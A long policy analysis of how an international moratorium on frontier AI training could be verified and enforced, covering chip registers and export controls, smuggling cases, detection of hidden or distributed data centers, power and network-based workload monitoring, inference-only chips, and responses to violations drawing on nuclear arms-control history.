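Nvidia already offers a version of the electronic location check, called Fleet Intelligence. Data center operators install an open-source program that reads data from their chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The program works with the H100's generation and the two after it, and for the newer two it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It cannot switch off a chip. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would do little against smuggling at first because operators could decline to install it.

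On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. It did not give a start date. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center chips.

The covered chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Their share of computing power may be higher, since newer chips are faster. But even if each equaled three H100s, they would make up only 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January estimate, and the stock has grown since. The requirement should raise coverage, although smugglers are the customers least likely to install the program honestly.

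Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened controls on China. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them in those countries. A location check would not have detected this, because the chips were all where they were supposed to be.

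In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center has needed a license if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and linked data centers count together toward it (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). Exporters are expected to keep records of how data centers check who owns their customers.

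The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A customer could therefore stay within the American rule while renting 47 times as many chips as MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and could use them to pass 10^24 FLOP in 38 days.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this suggests BIS thought it needed a change in the law.

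Congress is close to requiring tracking of exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century but had not passed this year's by early December.

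The semiconductor industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later decision to make its own tool mandatory makes his account easier to believe.

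The act might still produce weak checks. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that operators who know when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors routinely make surprise visits for the same reason. The committee's version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply when chips are exported or transferred, so it apparently would not cover chips already in foreign data centers until they moved.

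### Why export controls are not treaty verification

These tools exist to keep American chips away from China. A moratorium would need a register of all large clusters, including those in the United States. Chinese officials would want to know how many chips American companies have, and they couldn't learn that from Nvidia's requirement or the November rule. Neither would cover the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

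Fleet Intelligence sends location data to an American company, for use in audits by an American agency. China could not check that data, and it already objects to tracking features in American chips. Export controls also do not limit training, so an American company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in a data center that follows every export rule.

A single government can also withdraw its own controls. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

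Even so, a treaty body would benefit from taking over sales records, customer checks and location software that operators had used for years. It would need to open them to all parties, extend them to chips from every manufacturer and let each side's engineers examine the software.

### What has escaped export controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a long chain of resale that put the chips with "our customers' customers' customer". Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

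One customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, shows how hard it is to keep an accurate count. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 150,000 H100s, more than Fleet Intelligence was known to cover in November. Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's sites and "counted every one" of the chips.

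By the December hearing, Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed after it could not carry out some shipment inspections. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Whatever the investigation finds, chips can be moved after they are counted, so a count shows only where they were that day.

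Bloomberg reporters found servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The sales records helped trace the servers after they were found, but had not shown that they had left Malaysia. A treaty register with regular location checks could reveal such a move much sooner.

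Trade data alone reveals very little. C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of restricted chips moving along Southeast Asian routes, about the price of 450 H100s. Smuggling under export controls is also an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty, because a government hiding its own chips could have its police and customs service help.

### Signs of a hidden data center

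If the accounts show that chips are missing, inspectors have to find them. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to spot most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents by their size, electrical substations and waste heat. If a builder buried the power lines, satellites could detect the digging. Purchases of transformers, cooling equipment and network switches, or the technicians who install them, might also reveal a site.

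These signs are weaker if the data center shares a site with heavy industry. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none conceals a data center. A smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, so it would raise the site's electricity use by little more than 1%, which ordinary changes in production could hide. A cluster of 200,000 would raise it by a quarter. Inspectors could therefore use electricity records to detect a very large hidden cluster, but could easily miss a small one. Newer chips are harder to detect this way because they need less power for the same computation.

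Intelligence agencies have often misjudged what they could not see. In early 1960 American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Before the Gulf War of 1991, foreign agencies missed most of Iraq's effort to enrich uranium. In 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

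Small objects have been especially hard to count. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 nuclear warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed, which meant they had missed about a quarter of them. An error of that size in a country with 2 million chips would leave about 500,000 uncounted. Chip inspectors should do better, because commercial companies sold most of the chips and kept records, while the Soviet government built its warheads in secret.

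### Training across many small sites

Searches for large buildings work only if a violator needs one. Ordinary training favors a single large site because the chips exchange updates at every step. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training on a small model while sending about 500 times less data. In 2025 Google researchers tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) and found that, with two groups, it worked at least as well as ordinary training.

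In March 2026 a project called Covenant reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using participants' computers connected over the internet. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a standard approximation of training computation, gives about 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the ceiling in MIRI's draft. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger, and nobody has publicly shown that the same methods work efficiently at that scale.

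A violator with 10,000 H100s could divide them among ten sites that each draw about one megawatt, which is ordinary for a small factory. Satellites would be unlikely to spot those sites, but the extra staff, deliveries and network traffic might expose the project.

If 10,000 chips are missing from the register, splitting them among ten buildings doesn't hide the shortfall. As distributed training improves, sales records and serial numbers therefore become more important than satellite images. Rules also have to count linked sites together. The November rule does this, and so does MIRI's draft, which forbids owners to network small clusters past the limit.

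### A trial inventory

The parties could test how well chip accounting works in one country, with inspectors from a rival checking the results. Malaysia would be a useful place to start because it has many imported chips, and its trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American and Chinese inspectors could work there together.

Malaysia would first declare its chips, while Nvidia and other suppliers gave sealed totals to an independent organizer. The organizer would also hide a known number of chips in ordinary buildings and leave them off the register. Inspectors would then visit sites at short notice, reconcile the totals and search for any missing chips. The organizer could measure how many hidden chips the inspectors found, how long the search took and how many buildings they searched that had no undeclared chips.

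The parties should decide beforehand what would count as success. If they wanted to rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, the unexplained gap in the chip accounts would have to stay below about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of a stock of 2 million. A gap of 5% would be too large to meet that standard, however well inspectors monitored the data centers they knew about.

Malaysia has no advanced AI chip factories and its government would be helping the inspectors, so a good result there would show only that inspectors can trace imported chips when the host cooperates. To test whether they could also trace chips in a country that makes its own and might want to hide some, the United States and China would have to repeat the trial on part of each other's territory, including at least one Chinese chip factory.

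## Whether inspectors can tell what a known data center is doing

A complete register would show inspectors where the chips are, but not whether those chips are training a forbidden model. Chip-use verification is meant to determine that. Several research teams published measurements between June and November 2026, and the best method recognized ordinary training on a single chip almost every time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable result from a working data center whose operator was trying to cheat.

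### How training differs from inference

The updates that chips exchange at every training step are far larger than the messages inference needs. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates is about 140 gigabytes. A thousand-word answer to a user is about 6 kilobytes.

Training also needs more memory. To run a model, chips must store the weights and some working data for each conversation. To train it, they must also store a correction for every weight and running averages of earlier corrections, which in a common setup brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore fits on two H100s when answering questions but needs about 14 during training.

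Training and generating text also differ in their pattern of computation. Training alternates between heavy calculation and waiting for other chips. Generating text takes little calculation but a large amount of memory, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026).

Reinforcement learning is making these differences smaller. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Chips doing this work therefore look more like chips serving customers than chips doing older kinds of training did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

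Models can also become more capable through inference alone, by trying a problem repeatedly or reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that enough extra inference might reduce the training needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors had to monitor inference too, they could check that chips run only approved models, as *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests.

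### Limiting and copying network traffic

Article VII of MIRI's draft allows limits on bandwidth, the amount of data chips can exchange per second. These limits would slow training much more than answering users, because training sends far more data between chips. At one megabyte per second, 140 gigabytes of training updates would take about 39 hours to cross a connection, while a thousand-word answer would take 6 milliseconds.

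A bandwidth limit slows forbidden training, but inspectors cannot tell from it whether anyone is attempting such training. They have to confirm that the limiting device works and that no cable bypasses it. They also have to leave fast connections inside each group of chips that serves one copy of a large model. The limit becomes less effective as developers learn to exchange updates less often, using methods such as DiLoCo.

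MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) lists four claims that traffic copied by network taps could help prove:

- The operator runs only approved models.
- No undeclared training is taking place.
- Nobody is using approved models for banned purposes.
- Safety tests ran on the model the operator named, and not on a decoy.

Taps can prove these things only if they capture all or almost all of the traffic. MIRI estimates that the parts needed to stop data from leaving by other routes would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster, or under $30 million for 100,000 H100s. MIRI based this estimate on three weeks of research and assumed a guarded site with cameras and surprise inspections. It also accepted a leak of a few kilobits per second, because leaking the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three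 years at 5 kilobits per second.

Participants at the verification workshop that Cankaya describes found that taps may also conflict with strict security standards for encrypted traffic. Encrypting everything protects an operator's secrets from thieves, but inspectors then cannot read what the taps copy unless the operator gives them a controlled way to decrypt it.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

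Once inspectors have a record of a server's inputs and outputs, they can check whether the declared model produced those outputs. They pick some inputs at random, run them through a trusted copy of the model and compare the results with the recorded outputs. The results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences without letting a different model pass.

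The workshop's plan is to do this rerunning in a separate, secure cluster with tightly limited outgoing connections, to keep the operator's models and its customers' data from leaking. Cankaya says the approach should work even if neither side trusts the other's chips.

Amodo's pilot of this method uses a rack of H200s, which are H100s with more memory. It combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for comparing outputs despite rounding differences. The company is also working on memory wipes and power analysis. Its account of the pilot describes the equipment but gives no results.

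A matching sample shows that the declared model produced those outputs, but inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. If a site has 20,000 H100-equivalents and reruns show that the declared work needed 18,000, the other 2,000 could have performed 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. Or they may have been idle, since fewer people use AI models at night. The operator would have to either prove that the chips were idle or fill that time with declared work that inspectors could check.

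Rerunning can verify lawful training too. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors use the declared code and data to reproduce the training between one copy and the next. This will matter most after a moratorium ends, when inspectors have to check what a large run is doing, not just whether it exists.

### Checking and wiping memory

A verifier can also test whether a server has room for a hidden model. The verifier sends the server enough random data to fill the memory that the declared model does not use, then asks for pieces of that data without warning. If the server returns the pieces quickly and correctly, it is probably storing all the data, which leaves little space for anything else.

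Alternatively, inspectors can order the operator to erase the memory and reload only the approved model. This destroys any progress a secret training run has stored there. But each wipe interrupts service and leaves no evidence of what the server was doing before. Both methods cover only the memory that inspectors know about, so inspectors also have to open some of the servers and compare the parts with the declared design.

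### Measuring power

Power sensors require less cooperation from the operator. During ordinary training, power use rises and falls about once a second, because the chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a data center's power meter (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. With that much extra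 computation, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time to find it.

The meter detects training only by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can also set it off. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they chose the strength of the simulated inference signal themselves. A trial at a real site could therefore produce quite different rates.

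Sensors on individual chips pick up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current going into one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

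*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead used readings from the chip's own sensors, from more than 100 hours of operation, and reached about 98%. But both programs did worse on some disguises missing from their training examples. In the hardest cases, detection fell to 43% with the built-in sensors and 48% with the external probe, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back to at least 98%.

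*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a newer approach that does not need examples of cheating. A monitor compares the current a GPU draws with recordings made during declared work and flags anything that looks different. In a day of testing in November on an H200 at Amodo, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

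These are the best results so far, but they come from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. Nobody in the experiment tailored a disguise to defeat this monitor. The tests also left out reinforcement learning, in which many chips generate text much as they do in declared inference. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips triggering alarms together.

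The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When the recording left out some of that work, the monitor's alarm was on almost constantly, so inspectors would know that something was wrong. A contaminated recording was more dangerous because the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors can test whether the monitor reacts to known training, but Kimpson found that this check does not expose every kind of contamination, so they would need to control the chips while making the recording.

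Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record might fail to rule out. With A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so power measurements alone might rule out nothing. The figure fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under matching conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions.

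### Signed records from the chips

With on-chip attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature from anywhere and confirm that a genuine chip started an approved program.

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the key and the company that installed it. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on Nvidia when checking an American data center, and American inspectors would have to rely on Huawei when checking some Chinese ones.

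A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, would let chips prove that they had not carried out certain operations, by accounting for all their computing. This is close to what a moratorium needs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG as at an early design stage, and new security features would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

### How good the methods have to be

The 2026 post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets performance levels for methods that governments could install quickly. Its author would want at least one of these before feeling confident that the checks would substantially slow training with current algorithms:

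- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of the computation.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They recompute outputs precisely enough that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of the traffic.

The author knew of no demonstration that had reached any of these levels. In a later edit, the author was more optimistic, saying that development on short notice was feasible and that prototypes of some of the methods could be expected within a few months. The author considered memory checks and recomputation probably workable.

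The 5.9% figure for power records combined with rerunning comes close to the first level, since it leaves about 94% of capacity accounted for. But it applies only under the study's strictest restrictions, and it comes from measurements on chips rather than a demonstration in a data center.

Even 95% would not be enough for every agreement, because slowing training down is a lower standard than ruling out a run of a given size. In a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, 5% is 100,000 chips. If they could work together efficiently, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Using the same rough speed for each chip, the largest unexplained share that would rule out a forbidden run within a year is:

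| Chips under monitoring | To rule out 10^24 FLOP | To rule out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at one site | 0.08% | 8% |
| 2 million in one country | 0.004% | 0.4% |

No published method comes close to the strictest of these figures. Inspectors could accept looser figures if bandwidth limits prevented unexplained chips at different sites from working together, which is a good reason to combine methods. For a limit as low as MIRI's, switching off the chips that inspectors cannot check may be more realistic than measuring their use to within a few thousandths of a percent.

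### Replacing chips that can train

In early October, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" that would depend less on such measurements. Two of them told Nautilus that factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. The new chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and could also block unapproved models. The pause might last ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want it, provided each can confirm that the other is complying.

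Some chips could have one approved model built into their circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites the Taalas HC1 as an existing chip with built-in weights. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the pause's proposers argue that such chips are unattractive now because new models replace old ones so quickly, but that a pause would make the chips a better investment. But owners might have to scrap the chips if someone discovered a serious flaw in the model.

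OpenAI and Broadcom developed an inference processor in nine months, according to Shilov (2026) in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, which suggests that new designs could arrive quickly. But a chip that is good at inference may still be able to train models, so before approving a design, the parties would have to let skilled engineers try to train on it and measure how badly it performed.

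If the chips passed, most of the monitoring would move from data centers to factories. Inspectors would check what a small number of plants produced and take apart a sample of the chips. In a data center with only inference-only chips, inspectors would mainly have to confirm that nobody had swapped the chips. This would be far less intrusive than copying network traffic. Inspectors would also no longer have difficulty distinguishing reinforcement learning from customer service, because the chips could not efficiently do the weight updates that reinforcement learning requires.

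Existing chips remain an unsolved problem. Owners would phase them out only once factories were making enough replacements, so inspectors would need a census and all the methods above until then. William Fithian, one of the proposers, told Nautilus that the verification tools "are still being developed" and will probably take some time to become solid. A hardwired pause would therefore need chip-use verification most in its first years, when the tools would be weakest.

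Fithian answers that only very large violations would matter. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip was only as fast as an H100, the total would be at least 4 x 10^26 FLOP, and a project that size would be very difficult to hide inside a monitored data center. This is a strong argument for a pause that tries to keep AI near its present level, but it gives less support to MIRI's ceiling, which is 400 times lower than that total.

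It also weakens with time because, as Mint acknowledges, more efficient training could make cheating easier to hide. Owners would have to phase out the old chips at least as fast as efficiency improved.

The proposal would also prevent a government from resuming training within hours, because once owners had replaced their old chips, it would have to manufacture new training chips first. Mint would allow declared research on training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Those sites could be used to test monitoring on lawful training runs, and the results could guide the design of the next generation of training chips.

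### Verifying limits on research

Verifying the research ban is one of the weak points of MIRI's plan, although chip monitoring would help where new training methods need experiments on large clusters.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Scher describes the paper as early work and says some of these methods are not ready and others might be undesirable. The paper also leaves open which research governments would prohibit. This makes readiness hard to judge, because a ban on large experiments would be much easier to verify than a ban on thinking of better algorithms.

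### A public test of chip-use verification

Lucid Computing, a startup, is already running part of a good test. According to Amodo, Lucid has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment. The red team has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo reports no findings yet.

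A convincing public test would use the same rules on a larger scale. With a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the red team could attempt a complete run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The cluster should also run realistic customer traffic, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because monitors that work on controlled laboratory tasks may fail when many kinds of work share the same chips. Both American and Chinese engineers should be able to inspect the equipment and propose attacks.

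The organizers would publish in advance their limits on delay, false alarms, the share of computing left unexplained, and how much the equipment may slow lawful users. They would repeat the test on each new generation of chips.

The test would need two rounds, one for the moratorium and one for the rules that follow it. In the first round, all large training runs would be forbidden, and inspectors would have to find any that took place. In the second, some large runs would be allowed, and inspectors would have to identify runs that used undeclared code, exceeded the cap or continued after they should have stopped.

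## Whether a detected violation could be stopped

Even if inspectors found a forbidden training run on its first day, it could continue unless some government was willing and able to stop it. Fred Iklé made this point about the nuclear test ban then under negotiation in *After Detection—What?* (1961). He argued that even a high chance of detection will not deter a government tempted to cheat if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

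### Iklé's argument applied to a compute cap

In the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) considered four consequences for a violator: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought that sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might let a violation pass if a strong response endangered policies it cared about more.

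Iklé considered restoration a weak deterrent. A country that secretly tests a nuclear weapon gains an advantage if nobody notices. If it is caught, its rival merely resumes testing too, which leaves the two countries even. Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go beyond restoration and rearm, which meant paying more for defense and risking a faster arms race.

Under a compute cap, restoration would mean the other states resuming training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this response with invented payoffs. Each country values a halt that both sides keep at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A violator caught in time ends up in the race, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. The penalty is weaker for a government that never wanted the moratorium. If the violator valued the halt at only 1.2, the chance of being caught would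 have to be 91%.

The violator also has to believe that the others would resume training. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only the violator trains and 40% if both sides do. The honest country resumes anyway because it values control over advanced AI four times as highly as everything else it would gain from surviving. If it valued control only twice as highly, it would do better to keep waiting, and the violator would have no reason to believe its threat. The governments most afraid of dangerous AI are therefore the least believable when they threaten to resume, so they need a response that stops the violator's run.

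### From an alarm to a decision

The evidence has to persuade people who did not collect it. According to Roberts, many American allies did not believe the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

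An accusation about AI training might rest on evidence from a spy whom the accusing government will not expose. MIRI's draft makes this problem worse, because its technical body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. An American agency that gave the body a tip about a hidden Chinese data center would also be giving that tip to China. Readings from a meter that both sides had calibrated would be easier to share and harder for the accused to dismiss.

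The accusers also have to decide whether a company or its government is responsible. According to an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), law-abiding countries hesitate to blame a rival without proof, and rivals exploit the delay. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem by making each government answerable for training in its territory. A government that learns of a forbidden run must report and halt it. If a company acted alone, its government can have the power cut within hours, and a government that refuses is at least protecting the violator.

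The draft gives a government accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can go to the Executive Council, which may order more monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, or call for sanctions. The accuser can request a challenge inspection at any point, but if it waits for the explanation first, about six days could pass before inspectors enter the site, even if the Council approves the inspection immediately. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in half that time. After the full six days, a cluster of 100,000 would be about a fifth of the way to 10^26.

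The United States or China could also veto a finding against itself, and neither government has an obvious official to make the decision at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that responsibility for evaluating models is contested among several agencies in the United States, and that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered body to judge the risks of frontier AI.

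### How quickly each response works

The times in this table are rough judgments, counted from the order to act:

| Response | Time to take effect | Reversible? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a declared site | Minutes to hours | Yes | Someone on site has to obey the order |
| Disabling chips remotely | Minutes to weeks | Yes, unless the shutdown is permanent | The chips need the controls beforehand |
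| Cutting off new chips and servicing | Months to years | Yes | The violator keeps the chips it has |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Mostly | The violator has to change its mind |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | Partly | Developers can restart from a saved copy |
| Military force | Hours to weeks | No | It may start a war |

Sanctions are slow because they work by making a government poorer or more isolated until it gives in. Other governments have to agree on them, banks and exporters have to apply them, and shortages have to build up. Suppose this takes six months. A violator with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, about five months before the sanctions took effect. By then it could have hidden copies of the model, so the other parties would struggle to decide when to lift the sanctions. Writing the sanctions in advance would save some weeks of negotiation, but the economic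 damage would still take time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nine and a half months, so the same sanctions might work before the run ended.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply has a similar problem. If a tenth of its chips failed each year without replacement, a cluster of 100,000 would lose only about 800 during a 29-day run. Over several years, the violator may also find other suppliers. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei phones within a year of tighter American controls. He concludes that nuclear arms control is a good model for governing AI, but that "as an enforcement mechanism, the analogy collapses". His argument is strong against slow economic pressure but weaker against controls that the parties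 install before anyone cheats.

Koopmanschap and Barten found killswitches in four of the eight proposals they compared. They count MIRI's draft among the four, although Scher and colleagues describe mutual killswitches only as an optional addition. With these, American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut off the other country's clusters. Another option is a chip that stops working unless several countries keep renewing its license. The "pause button" plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would let an international body revoke such licenses or have chips deactivate themselves when they reached a FLOP cap.

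An expiring license can stop chips without anyone having to reach them. If licenses lasted a week, a violator with 100,000 H100s could perform at most about 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP after its last renewal. With daily licenses, the limit would be about 3.5 x 10^24. But most existing chips have no such lock, and engineers working for a state might remove one. A rival could also withhold renewal during an unrelated crisis, so a government might refuse to put licensed chips in anything its armed forces depended on.

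### Force between nuclear powers

MIRI's draft explicitly permits force. If credible evidence shows that a state is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but a party may skip them in an emergency. The party does not need the Council's permission to act, but it must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Parties may still lawfully target a state that has left the agreement.

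The parties would also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation. A nuclear power whose data centers had just been struck might not keep that promise, and an attacker could not count on it. Roberts notes that the coming of mutual assured destruction had already ruled out punitive military action when Iklé wrote. Scher and colleagues cite the military strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

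Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept limited strikes once they understand what superintelligence could do. That is plausible if the target is a weak state that ignored every warning. But before the United States or China struck the other, it would have to fear the training run more than a nuclear war. The country carrying out the run evidently would not share that fear, so it might dismiss the threat of a strike as a bluff until it was attacked.

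### The INF Treaty and North Korea

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014, but did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. Russia denied the violation throughout. Russia had deployed several battalions of the missiles by the time NATO's members jointly endorsed the American finding in December 2018. The United States withdrew from the treaty on August 2, 2019, five years after its public finding.

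Withdrawal was restoration in Iklé's sense, because it freed the United States to build similar missiles while Russia kept the ones it had. The five-year delay was about 60 times as long as 100,000 H100s need to reach 10^26 FLOP. But it may exaggerate how slow governments would be in an emergency, because Russia's missiles did little to change the nuclear balance when each side already had thousands of warheads.

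IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992 and soon found that plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which responded in May with a resolution that imposed no sanctions.

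The United States then negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its known plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decision. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a secret uranium program. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718 within days of the test, more than 13 years after the referral, but North Korea kept its weapons.

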